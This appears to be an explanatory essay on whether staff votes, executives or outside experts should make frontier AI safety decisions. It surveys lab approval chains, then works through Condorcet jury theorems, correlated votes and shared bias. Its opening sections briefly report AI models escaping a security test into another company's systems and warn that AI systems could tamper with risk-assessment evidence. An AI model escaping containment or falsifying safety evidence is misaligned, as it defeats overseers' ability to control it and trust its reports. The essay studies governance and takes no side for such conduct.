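# Should staff votes, leaders or experts decide high-stakes AI safety questions?

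## What is being decided, and who decides now?

Frontier labs are the companies that build the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Their safety decisions can affect people far outside the company and can be hard to undo. Senior managers currently make these decisions. Instead, staff could vote, outside experts could rule, or a group of ordinary citizens could hear the evidence and advise.

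AI labs already plan for having to decide whether a new model should take over most of their research, including the work of building its successor. Someone has to make that decision once a lab's researchers believe that a model they are testing could do the work. Handing it over might speed up progress enormously, and if the lab refuses, a competitor might do it first.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, sets a threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers for no more than five times their cost. Anthropic would also treat the threshold as crossed if AI progress doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation, and looked likely to accelerate further. Doubling means making two ordinary years of progress in one. Suppose that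 in an ordinary year labs use three times as much computing power and find algorithms three times as efficient, a ninefold gain overall. At double speed, the gain in one year would be nine times nine, or 81-fold.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a comparable level, called "Critical". A model reaches it if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI committed to halting further development at that point until it had specified adequate safeguards.

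### Three kinds of choice

Automating AI research, meaning that AI systems do most or all of the work of developing better ones, is hard to reverse because it changes how a lab checks for problems. Anthropic warns that by then AI systems might carry out much of the analysis behind its risk assessments and be capable of tampering with the evidence. A lab that discovered tampering late would have to work out which of its own results it could still trust. OpenAI warns that new capabilities and dangers could appear faster than its oversight practices could detect them.

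A pause is a deliberate stop to training or deploying more capable models, by one lab or by many. Pacing, a term also used in the staff petition *Pacing the Frontier*, means deliberately limiting the speed of development without necessarily stopping it. A lab can end a pause whenever it likes, but it may not recover the position it gave up. Anthropic also argues that if careful developers stopped alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Its original policy promised a pause if it could not put adequate protections in place in time (GovAI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*), but it dropped that promise in February 2026. One executive's explanation was that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead" (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*). The current policy still commits Anthropic to delay if it has a clear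 lead in highly capable models and cannot make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk.

Continuing development also has lasting effects, because a lab cannot take back a capability that others have learned to copy. In August 2026 OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold, according to its announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its models had earlier broken out of an internal security test and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, and an unreleased model called Astra was showing signs of dangerous hacking ability. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused any part of development over safety. Anthropic, which has similar technology, had reached a different answer days earlier. Axios' *OpenAI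 blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic said its most capable models would need no pause if the safeguards in its 186-page report were followed.

The third kind of choice is whether to release a model or withhold it. A company that runs a model on its own computers can switch off access, but it cannot take back the weights, the numbers that the model learned in training, once somebody has published or stolen them, or undo an attack that a user has already carried out. A company can also release a safer version of a model, as Anthropic did in June 2026 with Mythos, its most cyber-capable model. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) quotes a manager who called that release "deliberately more conservative".

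### Questions of fact and questions of value

All of these choices mix a question of fact with a question of value. Astra is a good example. On 7 August OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that the model had a "Critical" level of hacking ability, meaning that it could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems, and ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Whether Astra could do this was the question of fact. OpenAI ran more tests and announced on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), that the model met the threshold.

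The tests could not settle how much remaining risk the public should bear in return for the model's benefits, or how much the company should spend to reduce it. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. Whether that is too much or too little depends on people's values as well as on what the monitoring catches.

The other choices also involve both facts and values. When a lab considers automating its research, the factual questions are whether the model can do the work and whether people would notice sabotage. The value question is how much risk of disaster faster progress would justify. For a pause, the factual questions include what rivals would do and whether the extra months would produce better safeguards. The value question is how to weigh people who would gain from earlier technology against those whom haste might harm.

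Calling a system "safe enough" combines a factual claim about how likely it is to cause harm with a judgement about how much risk is acceptable. Thresholds also combine the two. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The definition in the *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which OpenAI wrote to meet legal duties, includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. No experiment could show which threshold is right, but once someone has chosen one, evidence can help show whether a model is likely to cross it.

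Anthropic addresses the two questions separately in its Risk Reports, which it plans to publish every three to six months. Each report assesses each threat and the overall level of risk, then explains whether the benefits justify that risk. But the same two executives approve both parts.

This distinction limits what mathematics can contribute. Jury theorems describe how often a group's vote is correct, so they presuppose a correct answer. They can apply when a hundred engineers vote on whether a model can break into a certain class of system, because the majority is either right or wrong. A vote on whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe is acceptable shows what the engineers would accept. Some philosophers think that moral questions also have correct answers. If so, the theorems could in principle cover them, but there are no agreed answers for testing who is good at such questions.

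Even factual questions can be hard to answer. Standard tests can rule out that a model is able to automate an entry-level researcher's job only if it scores below certain levels. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 4.6 reports that the model had roughly reached those levels. Anthropic relied instead on qualitative impressions and a survey of 16 employees, and concluded that the model did not have this ability. Other factual questions are never answered, such as whether a pause prevented an accident, because an accident that didn't happen can't be counted.

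### Who might judge, and the terms for comparing them

A lab's staff see unreleased models at work, but their careers and often their savings depend on the company. Its leaders, the chief executive and board, know more about its finances and competitors, and they answer for the results. Outside experts include safety researchers, specialists in fields such as biology, and professional forecasters. They may be freer to disagree but usually see less of the evidence. The public bears much of the risk and starts with the least technical knowledge. One way to involve the public is a citizens' assembly, in which ordinary people chosen by lot hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations.

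Competence here means the probability that a person answers a yes-or-no question correctly. Someone who answers by tossing a coin has a competence of 50%. A person's competence depends on the type of question, so a brilliant engineer may still be a poor judge of what a rival company will do.

A shared bias is a tendency among voters to favour the same answer, whether or not it is true. If everyone at a lab hopes for a launch, they will all be a little too ready to believe that the model is safe, and asking more colleagues will not correct the bias.

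Votes are correlated when they tend to be right or wrong together because the voters share information, influences or interests. If 500 employees all rely on one test report, most of them will be right if the report is sound and wrong if it is flawed, so their votes carry little more information than the report. Votes can be correlated in this way without being biased, because the flaw could have favored either side.

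Aggregation turns many judgements into one. A group can count votes, average its members' probability estimates, or give more weight to people with better track records. The method can change the result even when nobody changes their mind.

### Who signs off now

Anthropic and OpenAI both describe their chains of approval in some detail. In September 2026, OpenAI added guidelines for training runs to its older rules for deployment. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026), the company argued that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Ideally, this would be a "safety case", an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. In *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (2026), the journalist Bu Shuqing set out the approval steps, which OpenAI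 was then still putting into practice.

| | Anthropic: Risk Reports | OpenAI: deployment | OpenAI: training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4, 8 July 2026 | Preparedness Framework 2, 15 April 2025 | Safety-case guidelines, 28 September 2026 |
| Who assesses | In-house subject experts | Staff compile reports; the Safety Advisory Group judges the risk | Staff write a safety case; another colleague writes a dissent report |
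| Who recommends | In-house reviewers comment, and usually outside experts | Safety Advisory Group | The dissenter gives a separate view of the risk, and the training team must reply |
| Who signs off | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a person whom the chief executive names | Senior research and safety leaders, any of whom can veto the run |
| Role of the board | It hears of the decision, and in some cases must approve | It can reverse the decision | Its safety committee can see the safety case |
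| Formal say for staff | No vote; staff can comment and report breaches | No vote; staff can request summaries and raise concerns | No vote |

At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer is the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, normally learn of a decision after the two executives have made it. But they must approve the Risk Report when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models are dangerous anyway. A second check is sensible there, since a company in a race will always find that argument tempting.

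OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is not fully independent of the company's leadership, which appoints its members for one-year terms, picks its chair, and can decide without it. The training guidelines are stricter. According to Bu, the reviewers include the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one reviewer can stop a run by refusing to approve it. The leaders in charge of the run are also personally accountable for the safety case.

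These arrangements are still changing. In August OpenAI announced that it would revise the *Preparedness Framework*. Even who does the assessing is disputed. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI denies this (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

Outsiders can comment but do not decide. Anthropic must obtain an external review if a model crosses the research-automation threshold and the public version of the report omits too much for readers to judge it. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They are scheduled to publish their comments within 30 days, which may be after the executives have decided. OpenAI's advisory group can choose to ask for independent opinions.

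Staff have more access to information than power over decisions. Anthropic promises to show unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees. Staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, and Anthropic also promises to protect them from retaliation. If an employee thinks the executives followed every step and still reached the wrong answer, the employee can tell them so, but the executives can still go ahead.

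### What the law requires

Legislators have largely built on the labs' own safety frameworks, which GovAI notes served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to describe the internal governance that implements it. It also protects employees who work on safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or their superiors, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. The RAISE Act similarly requires developers to publish frameworks and report incidents.

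The EU's code of practice, a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, asks companies to assign responsibility for systemic risk at each level of management. It also asks them not to retaliate against workers who report concerns about that risk to the authorities. OpenAI has given oversight under the code to the board of its Irish subsidiary. None of the three gives employees a vote on whether to train or release a model.

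## When does a majority vote beat one good judge?

A majority vote can beat one good judge if the voters are right more often than wrong, there are enough of them, and they do not all make the same mistakes. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet showed how a group's accuracy depends on its size and its members' skill. As Owen, Grofman and Feld explain in *Proving a distribution-free generalization of the Condorcet jury theorem*, he asked when the majority decision of an assembly or court was likely to be "true", meaning the best available option by some ideal standard.

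### Condorcet's theorem

The theorem covers a choice between two options, exactly one of which is correct. Every voter has the same competence, p, which is above one half. The votes are independent, so learning that one person voted correctly does not change the chance that another person did. The option with more votes wins. *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks* (2025) lists two more assumptions: the voters have common interests, and they vote for the option they believe is correct.

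Under these conditions a larger group is more likely to be right, and the probability approaches 100% as the group grows. For an odd number of voters, n, the probability of a correct majority is:

P = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k from (n + 1)/2 to n

Here k is the number of correct votes, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. If three voters are each right 60% of the time, the chance that all three are right is 0.6³, or 0.216. The chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 0.432. These add up to 0.648, so the majority is right about 65% of the time.

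To see why a larger group does better, imagine two people joining a group with an odd number of members. They can change the result only if the group was split by a single vote and they both side with the minority. When they do, they either correct a wrong decision or overturn a right one. Corrections are p/(1 − p) times as common, so at a competence of 0.6 there are three corrections for every two new mistakes.

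The formula gives these probabilities of a correct majority:

| Competence of each voter | 1 voter | 11 voters | 101 voters | 1,001 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 40% | 25% | 2% | Under 0.1% |
| 0.51 | 51% | 53% | 58% | 74% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 75% | 98% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 99% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

A majority vote needs 17 people who are each right 60% of the time to match one expert who is right 80% of the time, and 41 to match an expert who is right 90% of the time. Each added pair of voters helps less than the one before. Going from one voter to three raises accuracy by 4.8 percentage points, while going from 15 to 17 raises it by only 1.4.

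The effect reverses when each voter is right less than half the time. If each is right 40% of the time, a majority vote is right less often than a single voter, and adding voters makes the wrong answer more likely, so the best group size is one. This could happen on a question where the evidence misleads most people.

These figures apply before anyone has voted. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) points out that the margin of the vote gives further information. If 14 voters are each right 70% of the time and a coin toss settles ties, the group has a 93.8% chance of being right. If the vote then splits 8 to 6, the chance that the majority is right falls to 84.5%. Only the margin matters here, so a vote of 8 to 6 is no more convincing than 2 to 0. By the same formula, if 101 people who are each right 60% of the time split 51 to 50, the majority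 has a 60% chance of being right, the same as any one of them alone.

### Voters with different abilities

Real voters differ in skill, but in a large group the theorem's conclusion still holds if their average competence stays above one half. In a small group it may not. Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983), in *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth*, give the example of a group with one person who is always right and two who are each right 28% of the time. Their average competence is 52%, but their majority is right only 48% of the time, because the two weak members can outvote the strong one.

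Feld and Grofman note that in practice the question is often whether adding particular people would improve a group's decisions. Suppose a judge who is right 90% of the time has been deciding alone, and two colleagues who are each right 60% of the time join with equal votes. Accuracy falls to 79% under majority vote. If the original judge were right only 65% of the time, adding the same two colleagues would raise accuracy to 67%.

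A group can often do better by giving its members unequal votes. *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (Nitzan and Paroush, 1982) considers people who share a goal but differ in ability, such as the heads of a firm's production, marketing and personnel departments. That paper and *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (Shapley and Grofman, 1984) both derive the best way to weight the votes. If the votes are independent and both options are equally likely to be right at the start, each vote should count in proportion to log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the voter's probability of being right.

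The rule follows from how evidence changes odds. A vote from someone with a competence of 0.9 multiplies the odds on the chosen option by 0.9/0.1, or 9, and a vote from someone at 0.6 by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. If five people at 0.6 vote against the judge at 0.9, their combined factor is 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, which is less than 9, so the judge's answer is still more likely to be correct. A sixth opponent raises the factor to about 11.4, which makes the opponents' answer more likely to be correct. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the group can add up weighted votes, with weights of about 2.20 for the judge and 0.41 for each of the others.

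Six such people can outweigh this judge when they all agree, because their unanimous answer is strong evidence. But six people who are each right with probability 0.6 seldom all agree, so it takes a majority vote of 41 to match the judge's overall accuracy. A group of that size will typically split about 25 to 16.

Shapley and Grofman show how weighting votes can improve accuracy in a group of five, where two members are each right 90% of the time and the other three 60%. An ordinary majority vote is right 87.7% of the time, less often than either of the stronger members alone, but a weighted vote is right 92.7% of the time. In effect, the weighted vote follows the two stronger members when they agree, and the weaker members help by breaking the tie when they don't.

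In other groups, the best rule is to let one person decide. If three people have competences of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70, the third person's weight exceeds the combined weight of the other two. If the first person improves to 0.65, the best rule becomes an ordinary majority vote. Although each person's weight depends only on their own competence, the power it gives them also depends on who else is in the group.

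### When nobody has measured competence

The weighting rule requires knowing how often each person is right. Shapley and Grofman suggest using track records or, where there are none, asking the experts to rate one another. Grofman and colleagues describe a way to estimate competence without knowing the correct answers, by counting how often each person agrees with the majority. But if most of the group shares a mistake, this method overestimates the competence of the people who make it.

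Bai and Wang (2022) proved in *Stability of Weighted Majority Voting under Estimated Weights* that imperfect estimates reduce accuracy only slightly if they are unbiased, meaning neither too high nor too low on average. But a short record is a poor guide to any one person's competence. Someone who is right 60% of the time has a one-in-six chance of getting at least eight out of ten questions right, and so of looking like an expert who is right 80% of the time.

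A frontier lab would struggle to collect even ten relevant answers. No employee has a long record of judging whether to hand AI research over to AI systems. The lab could test its staff on other questions, such as whether a model will pass a certain evaluation by a certain date, but it would then have to assume that people who are good at those questions are also good at the one it faces.

If a lab hasn't measured how accurate its judges are, it can count all votes equally or try to pick out the best judge. *Expert rule versus majority rule under partial information* (1993) compared these approaches when only the general spread of ability is known. Following the expert was far more likely than an equal vote to be the best possible rule, especially in large panels. That result doesn't show how much accuracy a lab would gain by choosing the better rule. Grofman and colleagues report early work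 suggesting that in large groups, even the best weighting of votes is only slightly better than a simple majority.

Whether a majority vote beats one judge depends largely on how well the lab can identify its expert. If one of 11 employees is right 90% of the time and the other ten are each right 60% of the time, a majority vote with equal weights is right 81% of the time. Appointing a single judge is therefore more accurate only if the lab has more than a 71% chance of picking the best one.

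### Better is not the same as infallible

Condorcet's theorem concludes that larger groups are more reliable and that huge groups are almost never wrong. In *Jury Theorems* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021), the philosophers Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann defend a version of the first conclusion and reject the second.

Their objection starts with the evidence that voters share. A secret ballot stops people from copying one another's votes, but they may still have read the same report. To treat their votes as independent, one has to consider each situation separately, such as when the report is sound and when it is misleading. The votes may well be independent within each situation, but the theorem then requires every voter to be right more often than wrong in all of them, even when the evidence is misleading, which is hardly ever realistic.

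Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore replace the requirement with a weaker one, that voters face helpful evidence more often than equally misleading evidence. Larger groups still do better under this assumption, but their accuracy levels off below 100%. The limit is the probability that the evidence is helpful, plus half the probability that it favours neither side.

Suppose that 90% of test reports are sound. Each employee is right 60% of the time when the report is sound and 40% of the time when it is misleading, or 58% of the time overall. A majority of 101 employees will be right about 88% of the time. No group, however large, will exceed 90%, so the lab needs better tests to do better than that.

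Incomplete evidence can lead to the wrong answer even when it is read perfectly. More voters can help if each brings new evidence, as when chemists run separate experiments on the same liquid. But Dietrich and Spiekermann point out that something about the liquid itself, such as its acidity, might spoil every test.

The claim that larger groups do better can also fail if the newcomers are less able, or if people put in less effort because they feel less responsible for the result. A larger group may have less time per person. *More, better or different* (Arrhenius and Markström, 2024) compares one judge with a committee of three sharing the same total working time. Suppose each person starts with a 50% chance of being right and gains ten percentage points for each day of study. One person with three days reaches 80%. Three people with one day each reach 60%, and their majority is right 65%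 of the time.

In this model, the committee does better at every time budget only if its members learn more than three times as fast as someone working alone. They might do so by dividing up the work or teaching one another. A lab that asks hundreds of employees to vote on a long risk report faces the same trade-off, since a few people who study it for a month may judge it better than hundreds who spend an afternoon on it.

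### Should anyone assume that voters are competent?

Romaniega Sancho (2021), in *On the Probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, asks what to expect of a large group when there is no evidence about its members' competence. The paper's model draws each voter's competence at random from a range of values that average one half, so that it favours neither good judges nor bad ones. Although some voters may be excellent, the probability that the majority's accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows is zero in this model.

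When good and bad judges roughly cancel out, the majority may be right, but adding more people doesn't make it reliably right. One side will usually have a small surplus, but this is only about as large as the random variation in the votes, so it never becomes decisive.

A small change in the starting assumption changes the result completely. A large enough majority is almost certain to be right if voters' average chance of being right is even slightly above one half, and almost certain to be wrong if it is slightly below, which is why Romaniega Sancho calls the theorem a "double-edged sword". This sensitivity also limits the argument, because a lab that has seen its engineers answer similar questions correctly 60% of the time has no reason to assume an average of one half. The result also concerns ever-larger groups of independent voters, so it has little bearing on a panel of 11. Still,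 it means that anyone who cites Condorcet in favour of a staff vote must show that the staff are competent on the question.

Weighting votes can make a majority reliable even when most voters are worse than a coin toss. In Romaniega Sancho's scheme, everybody gets at least one vote, and people who seem more competent get more, up to a fixed maximum. If some voters are better than chance, and the weights are accurate enough and rise steeply enough with competence, a large group becomes almost certain to choose correctly. Few voters would accept the alternative of log-odds weights, which give a negative vote to anyone who is right less than half the time, in effect counting that person's vote for the other side.

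Intelligence alone would be a poor basis for such weights. Romaniega Sancho cites an experiment in which people interpreted the same figures, presented as data on either a skin treatment or gun control. People with better mathematical skills gave better answers about the skin treatment. On gun control, people split along political lines, and those with better skills became less accurate. A later replication confirmed that people's politics distorted their answers, but found less clear evidence that mathematical skill made this worse. Romaniega Sancho suggests combining tests of rational thinking with tests of knowledge about the subject. A lab that used seniority or coding ability instead would first need to check that these predict good judgement about risk.

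## What happens when voters share a bias or the same information?

A lab's staff may vote for the wrong answer even if each of them is a good judge. They read the same test reports, listen to the same senior colleagues and work towards the same launch, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Condorcet's theorem assumes that voters err independently. When they share mistakes, adding voters helps less than it would if they were independent, and sometimes makes the result worse.

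### How many independent voters is a group worth?

Correlation measures how closely two people's votes go together. It is 0 if knowing that one person is right gives no clue about the other, and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. The effective number of voters is how many independent voters would give an average as informative as the correlated group's. It follows from the variance of the group's average, which measures how much that average would vary across many similar questions.

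Score each correct vote as 1 and each wrong vote as 0, so that the average score is the share of voters who are right. Let v be the variance of one vote and r the average correlation between two voters. The variance of the total score is v for each of the n voters, plus r × v for each of the n(n − 1) ways of pairing one voter with another. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

variance of the average = v × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

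The average of m independent votes has a variance of v/m. The two variances are equal when m is:

effective number of voters = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

| People voting | r = 0 | r = 0.01 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 3.3 |

A thousand staff whose votes have an average correlation (r) of 0.1 provide about as much information as ten independent voters. Adding another thousand would barely change this, because the effective number of independent voters cannot exceed 1/r, which is ten here.

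The effect depends on the average correlation over all pairs of voters, so strong correlation between close colleagues does limited damage. If 1,000 staff work in teams of ten, with a correlation of 0.5 inside each team and none between teams, the average is only about 0.0045 and the staff are worth about 180 independent voters. If people tend to make opposite mistakes, the average correlation is negative and the group is worth more than its headcount. For example, five voters with a correlation of −0.1 are worth about eight independent voters.

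At the other extreme, the simulations in *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making* included groups of up to 100 members who all checked the same clues in the same order. Each group decided as a single member would have, so its size made no difference. More varied groups gained from having more members.

### Why correlation alone does not settle accuracy

The effective number is a guide to how much information a group has, but it doesn't give the probability that a majority is right. That probability also depends on how the mistakes cluster, so groups with the same competence and the same correlation between each pair of voters can have very different accuracy. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (Braha and de Aguiar, 2026) credits the economist Serguei Kaniovski with showing this in 2010. Kaniovski also worked out how to calculate the best and worst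 cases.

Two hypothetical labs each have 1,001 voters who are right 60% of the time and whose votes have a correlation of 0.1. By the formula, each group is equivalent to about ten independent voters. In the first lab, each person copies the same colleague about 32% of the time, and that colleague is also right 60% of the time. The majority nearly always agrees with the colleague, so it is right 60% of the time, no more often than a single voter. In the second lab, the evidence is so clear in 13% of cases that everyone is right, and in the remaining cases each person has a 54% chance of being right. The majority in this lab is right more than 99% of the time.

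Condorcet's result can still hold when votes are correlated. Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, traces this finding to Ladha, who proved in 1992 that the majority in a huge group is still almost certain to be right if the average dependence between voters is small enough. Pivato extends the proof to other voting rules and to choices between more than two options. The average dependence has to shrink towards zero as the group grows, which happens when people influence only a few colleagues each but not when a whole company reads the same report.

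Ladha also studied groups in which the correlation between votes doesn't fade as the group grows. According to Braha and de Aguiar, Ladha's 1993 work found that under broad conditions the majority is still right more often than a single voter, but its advantage shrinks as the correlation rises. Pivato describes similar results by Ladha and Berg for opinions that spread by contagion. In one such model, the majority's chance of being right never approaches certainty as the group grows, though it stays higher than one person's.

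Small committees can lose even that advantage. Kaniovski and Zaigraev (2026), in *Dynamics of jury competence with correlated judgments*, give a formula for a jury whose members are equally competent and equally correlated. If three jurors are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 64.8% of the time with no correlation and 57.6% of the time with a correlation of 0.5. Three jurors do better than one only if the correlation is below one third, whatever their competence. Above that, two jurors too often make the same mistake and outvote the one who is right.

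The formula includes correlations between pairs of votes but leaves out any further correlation among three or more. This simplification works for a large jury only if the pairwise correlation is tiny, at most about 0.002 for 1,001 people. The formula is therefore useful for a safety committee but not for a company-wide ballot.

### When everyone relies on the same evidence

People who vote separately can make the same mistake for reasons other than a shared report. In their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Dietrich and Spiekermann include shared concepts and methods, which shape how voters read the evidence, and conditions unrelated to the question, such as a hot or noisy room.

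In their model, shared evidence limits what even a very large group can achieve. Take a safety report that points to the right answer 80% of the time, and suppose that each employee follows it with probability 0.7 and otherwise votes the other way. An employee is right by following a sound report or by rejecting a misleading one:

0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62

One voter is therefore right 62% of the time. A majority vote among 11 people is right about 75% of the time, because the group follows the report more consistently than any one member does. A majority vote among 101 people almost always follows the report and is right 80% of the time. No group can exceed 80%, because adding voters only makes the majority more likely to repeat the report's answer.

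An independent judge who is right 85% of the time, such as an outside evaluator who has run separate tests, could beat them all. Giving the evaluator a vote alongside the staff would lose most of that advantage, because one vote among a thousand almost never changes the result. In *Swarm Intelligence in Animal Groups*, a biological study of the same choice, whether to pool information or follow an expert likewise depends on how diverse the members' information is, as well as on how many members there are.

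The lab could also pay for more evidence. Suppose it commissions three reports from teams that share no data or methods, each right 80% of the time, and gives each report to a third of the staff. A large majority will then be right whenever at least two of the reports are, which happens about 90% of the time. Adding more voters who all rely on the same report could not achieve this. But the method only works if the reports are separate. Pivato cites a result by Dietrich and List that a group, however large, cannot be more reliable than the small set of sources on which all its members rely.

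### When everyone leans the same way

More evidence may not help if the voters share a bias. Galesic (2017), in lecture slides on group decisions, divides the error of a group's average into bias, variance, covariance and a part that nothing can remove. Adding people reduces the variance, which comes from each person's separate mistakes. It doesn't remove the covariance, which comes from mistakes they make together, or the bias, which is how far they all tend to miss in the same direction.

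A modest bias can do a lot of harm in a yes-or-no safety vote. Suppose staff must vote "go" or "stop" on handing AI research over to AI systems. Each person votes "go" 75% of the time when going is right, and still votes "go" 55% of the time when stopping is right, perhaps because they hope for a launch. They do respond to the evidence, since they vote "go" less often when it would be a mistake, but they vote correctly only 45% of the time when stopping is right. If the two situations are equally common, their competence is the average of 75% and 45%, or 60%.

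Condorcet's formula gives 101 independent voters with a competence of 60% a 98% chance of reaching a correct majority. The majority of 101 of these employees is right only 58% of the time across both situations, which is worse than one employee deciding alone. The majority almost always votes to go when that is right, but when stopping is right, each employee has only a 45% chance of voting to stop. The majority then votes to stop only about 16% of the time with 101 voters, and less than 0.1% of the time with 1,001.

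A secret ballot would not fix this, because nobody in the example is copying anybody else. The theorem fails because it requires voters who are right more often than wrong in each situation, and these voters meet that condition only on average. Calculating the effective number of voters would not reveal the problem either. The correlation between votes is 0.094, which makes 1,001 staff equivalent to about eleven independent voters. A majority of those eleven would be right about 75% of the time, but the staff majority is right only 50% of the time.

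Past results could also mislead the lab. If going ahead is right nine times out of ten, a majority of 1,001 will be right 90% of the time, compared with 72% for a single employee. The ballot would appear to work well while missing nearly every case in which the lab should have stopped. To judge whether staff votes are safe, the lab would therefore need to examine the "stop" cases separately, and there may be very few.

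The vote still contains useful information, because 75% support means something different from 55%, and a higher threshold for "go" could separate the two. The example shows only that a lean of this size would make a simple majority fail. Finding out whether real lab staff lean this way would take surveys and other evidence.

### When a smaller group does better

When voters share information, a small group may decide more accurately than either one person or everyone. Kao and Couzin (2014) reached this conclusion in *Decision accuracy in complex environments is often maximized by small group sizes* by modelling how animals choose between two options, such as feeding sites. Each animal votes according to one of two cues. Animals perceive one cue, such as a faint smell, independently of each other, while the other cue, such as a landmark, looks the same to the whole group.

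A very large group is almost certain to be right only if more than half of its members use the independent cue and read it correctly. Otherwise, it is right as often as the shared cue is, even when only a minority follows that cue.

Suppose each employee at a lab has a 75% chance of relying on personal experience with the model, which gives the right answer 60% of the time. Otherwise the employee follows a company report that is right 70% of the time. On average, 45% of staff will rely on their own experience and vote correctly. If the report is right, the staff who follow it raise the correct vote to 70%. If the report is wrong, the correct vote stays at 45%, and the majority of a large group chooses the wrong answer. The quarter of staff who follow the report therefore decide the outcome in effect.

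When the report is wrong, a group of 11 has about a 37% chance of including enough people with good evidence of their own to reach the right answer, while a group of 1,001 has almost no chance. When the report is right, a group of 11 will usually be right too. The best group size in this example is 27, with an accuracy of 78%.

The table compares the probability that a majority is right in this example and the others. The figure for the biased group applies when "go" and "stop" are equally likely to be correct.

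| Voters | 1 | 11 | 101 | 1,001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, each right 60% of the time | 60% | 75% | 98% | Over 99.9% |
| All relying on one report | 62% | 75% | 80% | 80% |
| Using their own experience or a shared report | 63% | 76% | 75% | 70% |
| Leaning towards "go" | 60% | 67% | 58% | 50% |

Kao and Couzin also varied the reliability of both cues from 50% to 100% to see how often larger groups decide better. If animals choose between the cues at random, large groups never become almost certain to be right. Large groups do become almost certain to be right in 18% of environments if animals use each cue in proportion to its reliability, and in 50% if they always use the more reliable cue. These percentages treat every combination of reliabilities as equally common, so they don't show how often large groups fail in nature, let alone in companies.

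Correlated information does not always favor small groups, however. In Kao and Couzin's second model there is one cue, and a condition such as a water current changes its reliability for everyone at once. Larger groups approach certainty of choosing correctly only if the cue stays better than chance in bad conditions, which it does in a third of the environments. The best group is usually either as large as possible or a single individual, and rarely in between.

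A mixture of easy and hard questions can also favour small committees. Galesic, Barkoczi and Katsikopoulos found in *Wisdom of Randomly Assembled Small Crowds* that moderate-sized groups often did best when accuracy was averaged across tasks of realistic difficulty. A large group gains on questions that most people get right but loses on questions that mislead most people. Suppose half the questions are easy, with each member right 80% of the time, and half are hard, with each member right 40% of the time. A group of five does best, with 63% of its answers right. A group of 101 gets nearly all the easy questions right and almost none of the hard ones, for an overall accuracy of 51%.

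The benefit of a small group depends on the mixture of easy and hard questions. If four in five questions were easy, the best size would rise to 13. If members were right more often than wrong on every question, and their mistakes were independent, there would be no upper limit on the best size. The Santa Fe Institute, where Galesic works, reports that groups of around five to seven randomly chosen members are likely to beat larger groups on decisions such as choosing a diagnosis. According to Galesic's slides, many real committees are about this size or somewhat larger, with 5 to 12 people on central bank boards and 6 to 15 on juries in most countries.

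Reducing the number of voters would not correct the staff's bias. Their overall accuracy is highest with 11 voters, but when stopping is the correct decision, a majority of 11 votes to stop only 37% of the time, less often than one employee alone. The smaller group does better overall because it avoids some of the larger group's failures.

A large organisation could also get some of the benefit of small groups by voting in teams and counting each team as one vote. According to *Modular structure within groups causes information loss but can improve decision accuracy*, dividing a group discards information, which can help when a shared cue would otherwise dominate. The gain may be slight. In the example with personal experience and a company report, 99 people are right about 75% of the time when they vote together and about 76% when they vote in eleven teams of nine.

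### Following a leader

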